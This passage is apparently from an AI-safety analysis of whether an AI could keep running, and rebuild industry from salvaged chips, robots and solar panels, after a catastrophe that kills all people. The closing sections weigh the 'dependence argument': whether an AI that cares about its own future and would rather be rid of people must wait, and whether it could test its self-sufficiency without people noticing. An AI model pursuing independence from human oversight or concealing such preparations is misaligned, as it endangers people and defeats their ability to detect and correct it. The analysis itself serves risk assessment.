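Von Neumann thought such a machine should meet four conditions. It must be able to carry out any computation, handle the kinds of material and energy it is made of, and build any machine that can be assembled from a given set of parts. It must also be one of those machines itself. He proved that a second, more abstract design met all four conditions. It was a pattern on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states.

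Self-copying machines are therefore logically possible, but the proof leaves out most of the engineering because the sea supplies finished parts. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. For example, a robot could easily reproduce if it only had to push a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

*Closure* is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. A factory with full closure can make all its components and all the tools needed to make them. *Are self replicating machines feasible* also includes information in the measure, and calls near-100% closure the most critical issue for self-replication. For an economy without people, that information would include skills that workers never wrote down.

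### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara designing a factory that could reproduce itself on the Moon. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed", which would then use only sunlight and lunar soil. The group wanted the seed to be able to make all of its own parts within a year.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a round factory that grows outwards and has eight subsystems. Five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the soil into flat slabs. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and haul the soil in. One subsystem separates the soil into useful elements, another makes these into parts and electronics, and a third assembles the parts into machines. The other subsystems are a power plant, computers and a network of radio beacons that the robots use to navigate.

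The group treated closure as a central problem and proposed an iterative method for finding and removing gaps. This is difficult because a machine that makes a missing part has its own parts, some of which may also be missing. To prove that the seed could copy itself, somebody would have to list every screw, washer and spring in it and show that the factory could make enough of each. The group argued that this was plausible but did not compile the list.

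The 100-ton figure is also weaker evidence than it might seem. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the group chose it partly because it was about the mass of four lunar landers, which NASA could plausibly launch. Nobody had shown that 100 tons of machinery would be enough. The group also considered letting people on Earth control the factory remotely, in which case much of the information would have come from outside the factory.

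Freitas and Zachary supported the idea with examples of factory automation from the time. A computer-controlled system at one American company could make about 500 different parts with three operators and a supervisor on each shift, where manual production would have taken about 30 operators. A Japanese government study planned a factory in which ten people would replace 750. Both factories still needed people, and neither made its own machine tools from ore. More than 45 years later, nobody has built the lunar factory or anything like it on Earth.

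### Why 96% closure is not enough

Suppose a group of machines can make copies of itself, except for the chips and precision bearings, which account for 40 kg of each 1,000 kg machine. The group's closure by mass, the share of its own mass it can produce, is 96%. If people left behind 1,000 tonnes of these parts, the machines could build 25,000 more of themselves, and then growth would stop.

Machines that could not make all their own parts would multiply as fast as machines that could, until their stock of the missing parts ran out. If 100 machines doubled in number every year, they would run out shortly before the end of the eighth year. Raising closure (the share of each machine they can make themselves) to 99% would make the same stock last for 100,000 machines, but would extend growth by only two years. At 99.9%, the stock would run out in the fourteenth year. Exponential growth uses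 up any fixed stock quickly, so an AI would gain much more by learning to make the last few parts than by finding a larger stock of them.

After growth stopped, robots could keep their population near 25,000 by moving chips and bearings from worn-out bodies into new ones, if those parts outlasted the rest of the machine. If the parts failed at 10% a year, the population would halve about every seven years.

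Mass can also be a misleading measure of closure. If each machine lacked only 40 grams of chips, one tonne of chips would supply 25,000 machines. A stockpile of small, light, durable parts could therefore give an AI decades to learn how to make them. It would have much less time to learn how to make fuel, which machines burn, or photoresist, which goes bad.

### How fast a closed economy can grow

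The world's industry already has almost complete closure, meaning that it makes everything it uses except sunlight, mined materials and human labor. If robots could do all the work people do, industry and robots together would form a closed system, and one could then calculate how fast it could copy itself.

The calculation is simplest for an economy with one product, a machine that can also serve as a raw material. Suppose the economy makes *X* dollars' worth a year and uses up a share *a* of it as inputs, which leaves (1 − *a*)*X*. It needs *b* dollars of capital, meaning buildings and equipment, for each dollar of yearly output, so its total capital is *bX*. A fraction *d* of this wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything it has left, this has to cover both the replacement of worn-out capital and growth at a rate *g*:

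(1 − *a*)*X* = *dbX* + *gbX*

Dividing by *bX* and rearranging gives

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*

This is the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. If *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, then *g* is 0.9 a year, and the economy doubles about every nine months. If each dollar of output takes four times as much equipment, so that *b* = 2, *g* falls to 0.15 and doubling takes 4.6 years. At *b* = 5, reinvesting everything only replaces what wears out, and above that the economy shrinks.

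Real economies grow far more slowly than this formula suggests they could. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the American economy produces and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building factories faster would be pointless when there are no extra workers to staff them.

### Many industries at once

An economy with several industries grows only as fast as its industries can supply one another. Suppose making a dollar's worth of steel uses up 20 cents of steel and requires $2 of machines. Making a dollar's worth of machines uses up 50 cents of steel and requires 50 cents of machines. Machines wear out at 10% a year.

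If steel were free, 50 cents of machines would produce a dollar of new ones every year, and *g* would be 1.9. But each dollar of new machines takes 50 cents of steel, and the steelworks have to make 62.5 cents' worth to have that much left after their own use. That takes $1.25 of machines, on top of the 50 cents' worth in the machine factory. So $1.75 of machines produces $1 of new ones each year, and the equipment needed for steelmaking lowers *g* to 1/1.75 − 0.1, or about 0.47.

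For hundreds of industries, economists put the same information into tables. Let *x* be a list of each industry's output. *A* is a table of the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, *B* a table of the capital it needs, and *D* a table of the capital it wears out each year. Steady growth requires

*x* − *Ax* − *Dx* = *gBx*

The left side is what remains of each product after the economy has used up inputs and replaced worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital the economy needs to grow at rate *g*. A standard theorem shows that one mix of industries gives the highest steady growth rate. An economy with a different mix has to build up its scarce industries before it can grow that fast.

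### Binder's calculation

Binder applied this method to the United States in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The data come mainly from the US government's 2017 tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors. In the first post, Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that technology does not otherwise improve. Binder also assumes that the economy reinvests all its output and doesn't trade with other countries.

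Robots and computers replace the workers, so the economy has to build both. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it operates around the clock. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including the building, power and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 relies on researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

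If labour were free and plants ran day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, the growth rate would be 0.85 a year. The cost of robots and computing lowers this to 0.788, Binder's central figure, at which the economy doubles in about ten and a half months. If both cost ten times as much, the rate is 0.46 and doubling takes a year and a half. That fall of two-fifths from the central figure seems significant, although Binder has since written that a tenfold increase in cost would not affect growth significantly.

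In this economy, construction would grow from about 5% of output today to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robot factories and data centres would make up only about 2%. Binder found similar growth rates for other rich countries, so the result does not seem to be specific to America.

#### Construction delays

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything, and this slows growth more in an economy that could otherwise grow faster. In a simple model without wear, an economy that could grow at a rate *r* with no delay grows at *g* = *re*<sup>−*gL*</sup> if new capital takes *L* years to come into use. With *r* = 0.9 and a two-year delay, *g* is 0.40. Better machines don't help much when construction is this slow, since doubling *r* to 1.8 raises *g* only to 0.57.

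Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay between adding material and finishing the factory is about half the construction time. Binder assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

#### Ores and fuel

Miners take the best deposits first, so a growing economy needs more equipment for each tonne of metal. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. These changes reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small industry. The reduction would be smaller if manufacturers replaced some of the copper with aluminium.

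Oil is scarcer. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and the rest could support roughly one doubling of the world's capital but not a fivefold increase. Gas would last considerably longer, and coal even longer. If oil and gas production needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

An economy that ran entirely on electricity would avoid this problem but grow more slowly. At projected 2030 costs, its growth rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not keep a steelworks running overnight, so a solar economy would need more batteries or have to stop some work after dark. Solar power with no storage allows a rate of 0.68, but only if industry can use the electricity as it is generated.

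The table assumes that plants run day and night, and adds the main costs one at a time. The mining row doubles the capital needed for mines and wells, to allow for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
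| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row would not apply if everyone had died, so the most relevant of these results is a rate of about 0.6 a year. The rates for full electrification suggest that the actual rate could be lower.

### The transition, and better methods

These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out how long the American economy would take to reach that mix, starting from full automation and keeping household consumption at its current level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Utilities, mainly electricity, are already large and need a lot of capital, so their first doubling takes 2.4 years and their second takes another 1.4. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling takes about four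 years. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. Factories made only tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026.

Part 3 lets production methods change, but only to current or past ones. Companies now use a lot of machinery to save on wages. If robot labour were cheap, older methods with more workers and less equipment could be better. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers, which uses less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. He estimates that choosing the best methods from several decades, along with other improvements, would raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, so the economy would double every four to eight months.

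This estimate is less reliable than the one in the first post. One of the improvements is cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and the figures for how far designers could take this are guesses from the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The older tables also cover an economy without robots or modern computers, so Binder assumes that the 2017 economy supplies both.

### A rougher estimate

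Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar answer with much simpler calculations in Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In one, they observe that American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year. If all that output went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They then shorten this estimate to a year or less, mainly because AI could manage factories better.

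Davidson and Hadshar's other calculation estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might produce six times as much, or $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year, because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots.

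The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two studies are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the manufacturing calculation, and they put less weight on the other calculation. Both studies also assume that robots can do everything.

Forethought expects growth to start with AI directing people through phones and cameras. Better-directed workers, better-run companies and former office workers taking up manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. Forethought also cites human help as a reason the first doublings of the robot population might be fast. After the catastrophe, robots would have neither the tenfold gain nor human help, and would have to start from whatever they could already do alone.

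Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. They think the number of robots might double one to five times before the growth rate doubled, and that doubling could eventually take days or weeks. They base the final speed on animal populations, since fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. That suggests physics allows fast reproduction, but a machine economy would also have to reproduce complex equipment, such as lithography machines, that fruit flies don't need.

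### If the people were gone

Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The same limitation applies after a catastrophe. The growth rate describes an economy that is already fully automated and working, but the economy left just after the loss of its people might be neither fully automated nor working.

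Without people, the economy would no longer have to produce food, housing or consumer goods. Binder's calculation of the maximum growth rate already leaves these out, so that rate wouldn't rise, but the transition could be shorter. Electricity is the slowest important industry to expand, and homes, shops and offices use well over half of America's supply. If the power stations were still running, industry could use that electricity immediately instead of waiting years for the first doubling.

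Factories could also do without offices, canteens, car parks and payroll departments. In Part 3, removing everything that exists only for human workers raises the growth rate from about 0.68 to 0.88. A machine economy might also face fewer constraints on burning coal, since much of the harm from a hotter climate would fall on people and farms.

An AI could take apart buildings and equipment that nobody needed any more. Binder found that doing this while people were still alive would speed up the growth of utilities by a few months at most. One reason is that people are using most of the equipment, which would no longer be true after the catastrophe. The other reason, which would still apply, is that much of the surplus is housing, which is not much use for building a factory.

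Binder argues that if robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people freed from those tasks could do the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. With nobody alive to do the remaining task, production would stop if that task was essential and couldn't wait.

Many plants would also be idle because the grid had failed or their supplies had run out. In the one-product example, with *b* = 0.5, an economy that could use only a tenth of its equipment but maintained all of it would effectively have *b* = 5 and stop growing. It could instead let the idle nine-tenths rust and grow from the working tenth at the original rate of 0.59 a year, regaining its former size in about four years. An economy reduced to a thousandth of its size could regrow in about 12 years.

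Missing industries are therefore a much greater danger than a small starting size. The 12-year figure depends on the surviving thousandth containing a working piece of every essential industry, and on those pieces being able to supply one another. A region with hundreds of steelworks but no way to make bearings would be worse off than one small town that could make both steel and bearings.

Such gaps are hard to see in Binder's tables, which measure sectors in dollars and include photoresist as a tiny part of one chemicals sector. The tables also treat the United States as a closed economy, as though American factories could make whatever the country now imports. In Part 2, existing trade continues. After a catastrophe, ships would have no crews, and America could not get lithography machines from the Netherlands or advanced chips from Taiwan. An AI that controlled driverless ships could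 restore some trade, but only if it also had robots at both ports and working factories at the other end.

The tables also assume that an industry works equally well at any size. Steelmaking can work at a much smaller scale, but advanced chipmaking probably can't.

### The dispute over chips

An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States thinks even very capable AI would not speed up chipmaking much. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the engineer considers an AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that over the next two or three years, this AI would raise the growth of production capacity for advanced chips from 14% a year to only 17% to 18% a year, even if it also had capable humanoid robots.

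Most of the limits are physical. ASML takes four to five months to assemble one of its most advanced lithography machines, or seven to nine including installation at the customer's factory. Its suppliers need time to grind the lenses and mirrors and to expand their plants. A new production process typically takes one to two years of test runs before enough of the chips work. AI could analyse each run much faster, but it couldn't move the wafers through the factory any faster. Simulation would not replace the runs, because a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350 in ways no model predicts.

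The engineer is moderately confident about these obstacles but calls the growth figure a guess. The figure also covers only a few years, while existing suppliers still limit growth. Over ten years, an AI could build more lens factories as well as more chip factories.

A reader raised a similar objection with Binder, suggesting that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chipmaking is a small enough part of the economy's capital that a growing economy could make up for slow production by building more chipmaking capacity. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. His answer also assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. He accepts that chips could slow growth considerably if AI needed a thousand times more.

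The engineer and Binder disagree partly about timing. The engineer asks how fast chipmaking could expand from where it is now, while Binder's reply concerns an economy already reorganized for growth. They also disagree about how far AI could shorten each step. Part 3 assumes that automation could cut most manufacturing times to a third, including the three months it takes to process an advanced wafer. Wafers probably spend some of that time queueing between machines, which better scheduling could reduce. The time a wafer spends inside each machine would be much harder to cut.

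The engineer's argument against humanoid robots depends on having people to train. He sees little benefit in the robots because the factories already run themselves apart from repairs, and an entry-level technician takes only eight to ten weeks to train. Without people, robots would have to do all the repairs, and he warns that a robot might confuse two similar seals and fit the wrong one, causing enormous losses.

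How soon the AI would need new chips depends mainly on how much computing it uses for each robot. Binder's central figure is 130 workers per server, so running the equivalent of 100 million workers would take about 770,000 servers. At 12 kilowatts each, they would draw about 9 gigawatts, a sixth of the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. The chips people left behind might therefore be enough to run a large industrial economy, if their data centres still had power. If AI needed 100 times as much computing per robot, the servers for the same workforce would draw more than 900 gigawatts, and existing chips would support only a small workforce.

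The old chips would also fail gradually. At the failure rates of the Titan supercomputer and Cao and colleagues' second-hand cluster, half would have failed after roughly 11 to 19 years. Robots also need simpler chips to control their motors and sensors, but older, less demanding factories can make these. An AI that could get those factories working might have a decade or more to rebuild the rest of industry before it had to make an advanced chip. If it couldn't get them working, every new robot would use up part of a fixed stock of simple chips, like the machines that each needed 40 kg of parts.

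## Rebuilding from salvaged equipment

An economy that regrows from a thousandth of its size still starts with a working piece of every essential industry. *Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), revisited the old idea that a superintelligence might appear suddenly and need very little computing power. In the discussion that followed, Byrnes imagined a far smaller start. In his scenario, everyone is dead, and one AI about as clever as John von Neumann runs on a single chip with a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. The robots can run another copy of the AI on each chip and panel they find, and they can build more robots from scrap. Byrnes expects this group to grow until it can make its own chips, however long that takes.

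### What would break first

Byrnes was answering a reader who thought that robots, chips and solar panels would stop working within weeks or months of modern industry's collapse because they depend on it so heavily. He asked what exactly would break, since solar panels can last 30 years and GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if an AI that can't replace them keeps them clean and cool. If one robot broke, he said, the other could repair it.

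The reader answered that the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He acknowledged that home solar systems where he lives switch off when the grid fails. But he thought an AI with a robot could get around that, as a resourceful electrical engineer could, with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panels. The reader had not realised that the panel was independent of the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

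Byrnes clearly won this part of the argument, but if the panel switched off with the grid, the AI would lose power too and couldn't direct the rewiring he proposes. At least one site would therefore need a power supply that already worked without the grid.

The two may also still disagree about what "slowly" means. The reader had earlier guessed that AIs that had not automated the economy beforehand would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to sustain robot production. One reason was that easily accessible resources would be scarcer. That seems wrong for a small population, because an abandoned city is a richer source of materials than any mine. The copper in a power cable, for instance, is already nearly pure. The other reason was that the AIs would have very little computing power, which depends on how many chips they could find and how many each robot needed.

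### Can crude robots build better ones?

Another sceptic expected a lone robot and its panels to wear out long before they could make a new chip. Byrnes agreed that a single robot wouldn't get much done, but said it might build a second, cruder robot from car parts, and the two could then find parts for a third and fourth. He pointed out that students have built remotely operated robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, although they have no fingers. The sceptic suspected that each generation would lose some reliability and finesse, and that the work would wear out the original robot.

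A simple model shows what has to be true for Byrnes to be right. Let *b* be the number of robots that each robot builds in a year, and *d* the number of permanent failures per robot per year. If both stay constant, *R*<sub>0</sub> robots become

*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> *e*<sup>(*b* − *d*)*t*</sup>

after *t* years. Suppose there are 1,000 robots at the start, each builds one robot a year, and failures run at half a robot per robot per year. Then *b* − *d* is 0.5, and the population reaches a million in about 14 years. If 1.2 robots fail per robot per year instead, the population halves every three and a half years and dies out.

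A good mechanic with a pile of parts could easily build one robot a year. A robot that worked 6,000 hours a year would do about three years of full-time human work in that time, but it would also have to find and test the parts, collect solar panels and repair other robots. The robots of 2026, which mostly need people to keep them working, could not do all this.

The sceptic's worry about lost finesse is, in effect, that *b* falls with each generation. If each generation built 20% more slowly than the one before, each original robot would build one robot a year, but each robot four generations later would build only 0.41. With *d* at 0.5, those later robots would fail faster than they could build replacements.

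This need not happen, because the parts that need precision would come from human factories. A salvaged motor is as accurate as it was before, even if a clumsy robot bolted it on. Toolmakers can also make accurate things with less accurate ones. For example, if they rub three rough metal plates against one another in turn, all three eventually become flat. An AI could check each new robot against the best existing one and use only the best to build more. Wear on the original robots is harder to avoid, because they would have to do most of the early work.

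### Accidents and the size of the first group

A very small group can also die out through bad luck. If robots fail and build independently at random, and *b* is greater than *d*, the chance that a group of *n* robots eventually dies out is (*d*/*b*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Byrnes's two robots would have a 25% chance of dying out with *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, and an 81% chance with *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. The true risk is probably higher, because one fire could destroy both robots, or the only chip. Byrnes thinks many such groups would in reality be scattered around the world, which would make it much more likely that at least one survived.

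Jurkovic, arguing with Gwern, described a larger minimum of a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen human-level robots. With 36 robots, the chance of dying out would be about 2% even at *d* = 0.9. Much of this equipment exists in 2026, including factories that make thousands of humanoid robots, but human-level robots do not.

The robot factory would be of limited help because it assembles parts that other companies make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) treats the supply of components as a limit on robot production even with the world's industry intact. Without people, the factory would use up its stored parts and then depend on salvage. Its test equipment and assembly tools would still help robots to build faster and more accurately.

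Jurkovic had also doubted that he could last more than a few years with 10,000 robots, and Gwern asked why they should all break irreparably in that time. The model supports Gwern's objection. Even if the robots built no replacements, about 820 would still be working after five years at *d* = 0.5, and nearly 70 after ten. But making a chip, which Jurkovic also doubted he could do, is much harder than lasting that long.

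### What people would leave behind

Homes probably contain more GPUs than data centres do. Byrnes thinks the reverse, that an AI could find decent GPUs in every house on the street and hundreds of millions more in big data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought dedicated AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which about 16 million were in operation. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100 equivalents according to their computing power. Gaming computers and consoles probably contain hundreds of millions of weaker chips, which an AI would have to collect house by house.

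Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold over a year, which would bring it to roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The chips' capacity to run AI agents grew even faster. A catastrophe a year later could therefore leave more than twice as much computing power to salvage.

The number of chips robots could salvage would also depend on where the robots were. About 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Robots near a cluster of American data centres would have more chips than they could use, while robots in most other countries would have only what they found in houses.

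Motors could run short sooner. Old factory arms would be a much better source of parts than humanoids. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) says that Fanuc alone has installed more than a million industrial robots, whereas Figure had shipped about 150 humanoids when investors valued it at $39 billion. If each of the world's 5 million industrial robots has six precise motors, those 30 million motors would be enough for two million two-armed robots with 15 motors each. That is almost exactly how many new robots it takes in the model to grow from 1,000 to a million, because about half of them fail along the way. For more motors, the AI would have to reuse those from failed robots, wind new ones, or use the cruder motors in cars and washing machines. Many factory motors would also be too heavy for robots without wheels.

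Simple chips are much more plentiful. In TechSpot's *Arm CEO says physical AI will replace most factory workers within a decade*, the chief executive of the British chip designer Arm says most people rely on 50 to 100 chips based on its designs. Even if that is true of only two billion people, they rely on at least 100 billion of these chips. Two million robots with 50 simple chips each would use a thousandth of that number. It would often be easiest to take a whole circuit board, such as the one that drives a washing machine's motor, since its chips already work together.

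The table gives rough stock figures and typical engineering estimates of how each item ages. Nobody has measured how this equipment would fare after decades of neglect.

| Item | Rough world stock | What fails in storage | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 50 million H100-equivalents | Damp corrodes the contacts and circuit boards | Decades if dry and switched off |
| Solar panels | Over 2 terawatts, at least 5 billion panels | Electronics fail before the panels | 25 to 30 years or more, but 10 to 15 for inverters |
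| Electric car batteries | Over 70 million | Cells age slowly, and draining them fully ruins them | 10 to 20 years if cool and partly charged |
| Ordinary car batteries | Over a billion | Plates deteriorate once the charge runs down | About a year without recharging |
| Industrial robots | 5 million | Grease hardens and seals crack | Decades for most motors |
| Petrol and diesel vehicles | Over a billion | Fuel goes stale and tyres crack | About a year for petrol, 5 to 10 for tyres |

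The ordinary car batteries in Byrnes's plan are among the first things to go bad, so an AI would have to collect and charge them in the first year or use batteries from electric cars instead.

Solar panels, by contrast, are plentiful. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips it tracked would draw over 10 gigawatts, and cooling and other equipment roughly doubles that. Panels produce about 15% of their peak output on average, so running all those chips would take around 130 gigawatts of panels, less than a tenth of the world's stock. But few panels are near the chips, so robots would have to move millions of them.

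### Whether the chips run out

Evidence conflicts on how long the chips would last. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* uses faults during Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. At that rate, half would have failed after about seven years, and a quarter would still work by the time there were a million robots. The true failure rate is probably lower, because a reset would clear many of those faults.

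Cooling makes a large difference to how long GPUs last. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at the part of the Titan supercomputer nearest the cold-air supply, where more than 90% of the lowest GPUs survived six years, compared with just over 60% of the highest. At a constant failure rate, the lowest ones would have a half-life of about 40 years, which fits Byrnes's claim that careful treatment could make GPUs last for decades. Chips that an AI kept switched off in a dry room might last even longer.

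The number of chips each robot needs matters far more than how long the chips last. Byrnes thinks an AI as capable as a person could run on about one chip, but he notes some people expect a robot to need 10,000 good GPUs. The next table shows when the robots would run short of working chips and how many robots there would be by then. It starts with 1,000 robots and 50 million H100-equivalents, uses the same rates as before (*b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5), and assumes the AI could reach and power every chip.

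| H100-equivalents per robot | Chips with a 7-year half-life | Chips with a 40-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 years, 8.4 million robots | 21 years, 35 million robots |
| 100 | 10 years, 180,000 robots | 12 years, 410,000 robots |
| 10,000 | Under 3 years, 3,800 robots | 3 years, 4,700 robots |

If each robot needs one chip, good motors would run out before chips did. If each needs 10,000, the robot population would stop growing almost immediately, and a few thousand robots would then have to learn to make chips while their own were failing.

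Robots in 2026 already run some of their control models on onboard computers, so 10,000 chips per robot seems far too many for moving hands and feet. One commenter suggested that the computer in a self-driving car would be about enough. Designing a chip factory would take much more computing, but the AI needs to do that only once for all the robots.

### Smaller models and simpler chips

Cotra suggests that AIs might reduce their need for chips by *distilling* themselves, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In the model with a seven-year half-life, cutting the chips needed per robot to a tenth would postpone the shortage by about four years and let the robot population grow nearly seven times larger. Another participant in the Jurkovic discussion thought that a few doublings in efficiency would let an AI recover, and that these might take only weeks or months at the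 pace of progress he expected by then. A critic replied that the AI would need more than a few robots to keep chip factories supplied with things like ultra-pure water. The participant answered that better software would probably make new chips unnecessary until the AI's technology was much more advanced.

Distillation takes a lot of computing, though, and a site with only 20 working chips could do little of it. The AI would need to make the smaller models while a large data centre still had power, or find ones that companies had left on disks.

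The AI would still eventually need new chips. Byrnes points out that companies designed the current supply chain to make chips cheaply in huge numbers, and that an AI that didn't care about cost might manage with a simpler one. Instead of ASML's machines, it could use *electron-beam lithography*, which draws circuits directly with a narrow beam of electrons. Electron-beam machines are much easier to build and can draw finer details, but they are extremely slow because the beam draws the pattern bit by bit. Byrnes imagines millions of them in warehouses covering square kilometres.

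Suppose an electron-beam machine took three weeks to draw one layer on a whole wafer, and an ASML machine took 20 seconds. Matching the ASML machine would take about 90,000 electron-beam machines, but an AI wouldn't need that much output. If a chip covered a sixtieth of a wafer and had 60 layers, one electron-beam machine could draw all the layers of a chip in three weeks, or about 17 chips a year. A thousand machines could draw 17,000 a year. That is tiny by the chip industry's standards, but it would replace the yearly losses from a stock of about 180,000 chips with a seven-year half-life.

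This weakens the argument that advanced chipmaking can work only on a huge scale, but the AI would still have to get hundreds of other steps right, and electron-beam lithography needs a resist too. It would probably do better to begin with older designs, which have fewer steps and tolerate more dirt. A chip made with 2004 methods holds about a hundredth as many transistors in the same area as an H100 and uses far more electricity for the same work. It would be good enough to control a motor. It would be a poor replacement for an AI chip, but an AI with plenty of solar panels and no deadline might accept it.

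### Machines modelled on biology

A bacterium makes all its own parts, repairs many of them, and can copy itself within hours from common materials, all of which is hard for a machine economy. Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run inside similar microscopic machines, built largely from carbon and oxygen. Byrnes argues that because brains exist, it must be possible to grow computers like them in vats, with robots to tend them and plants as raw material. An AI that could do this would not need quartz mines, lithography machines or rare metals.

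Brains show that physics allows such computers, but not how long inventing them would take. Nobody can build an artificial cow that turns grass and water into more cows, although real cows are easy to study. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any human could develop radically new technology. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify giving a very low probability to a route through tiny self-copying machines. Lee expects that enough smart AIs would find some solution, but thinks it might take decades. Forethought's account of industrial growth puts nanotechnology last, after robot factories.

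Nobody knows how to load an AI model into living tissue, whereas a model saved on a disk can run on any suitable chip within minutes. A grown brain might therefore have to learn everything from experience, as a child does, and the AI would lose its ability to copy skills instantly. Tiny machines would not help much with heavy work unless they could grow into something large enough to replace a pump.

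The research would also be harder after a catastrophe. Biology laboratories depend on freezers, pure chemicals and delicate instruments, and most frozen samples would thaw within days of a blackout. One of Byrnes's critics thought any technology that could replace modern supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments. A year seems very optimistic for a few robots in an abandoned laboratory.

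Existing organisms would be useful much sooner. Robots could press seeds for oil to lubricate machinery, ferment crops into alcohol for fuel, and cut timber for buildings, all without inventing anything. Growing a computer would be a realistic way to recover only if the AI had done most of the research while laboratories still had staff and suppliers, or if salvaged chips lasted long enough for it to work on the problem for decades.

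## Whether dependence on people protects them

An AI that needed staffed laboratories to invent a grown computer would have a reason to keep the staff alive. The same goes for the people who mine its quartz and repair its power lines. According to the *dependence argument*, an AI that needs people to survive would therefore not kill them all. The argument has four premises:

1. Without people, the AI would soon stop running for good.
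2. The AI cares about its future.
3. It knows that it would not last without people.
4. It cannot become self-sufficient quickly, or without people noticing.

If all four premises are true, even an AI that would rather be rid of people has to wait, which gives people time to notice its preparations. The argument doesn't assume that the AI is friendly, so it appeals to people who doubt that developers can control what an AI wants. But any premise could be false, and the first could become false while AI still relied on people for a great deal.

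### Heninger's argument about testing

In one of the fuller versions of the argument that dependence protects people, a post for AI Impacts, Heninger grants that an AI might work out how to run its whole supply chain by itself but thinks it could not be confident of this without trying. An AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on untested abilities. Better robot hands would reduce that risk, but they would not prove that the AI had the chip engineers' unwritten skills.

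An AI could test beforehand whether it can run industry without people, but Heninger expects that people would notice. It should be much easier to tell whether a superintelligent AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid than whether it is lying about its goals, which is very hard. People might even propose such a test themselves, for example by asking an AI to design von Neumann probes (spacecraft that copy themselves), a request Heninger considers obviously dangerous.

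One reader complained that Heninger had not tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had missed obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that such an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. A solar-powered site with a store of salvaged chips is one such partial solution.

Heninger's point about testing is most convincing for the supply chain as a whole. An AI could test many steps separately, such as a robot repairing pumps or another servicing chipmaking machines. But some failures would appear only when nobody was around to deliver a missing part, and no company has a reason to run without people for a year to find them, so the AI would have to guess how well the steps worked together.

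### Whether it has to be ready on the day

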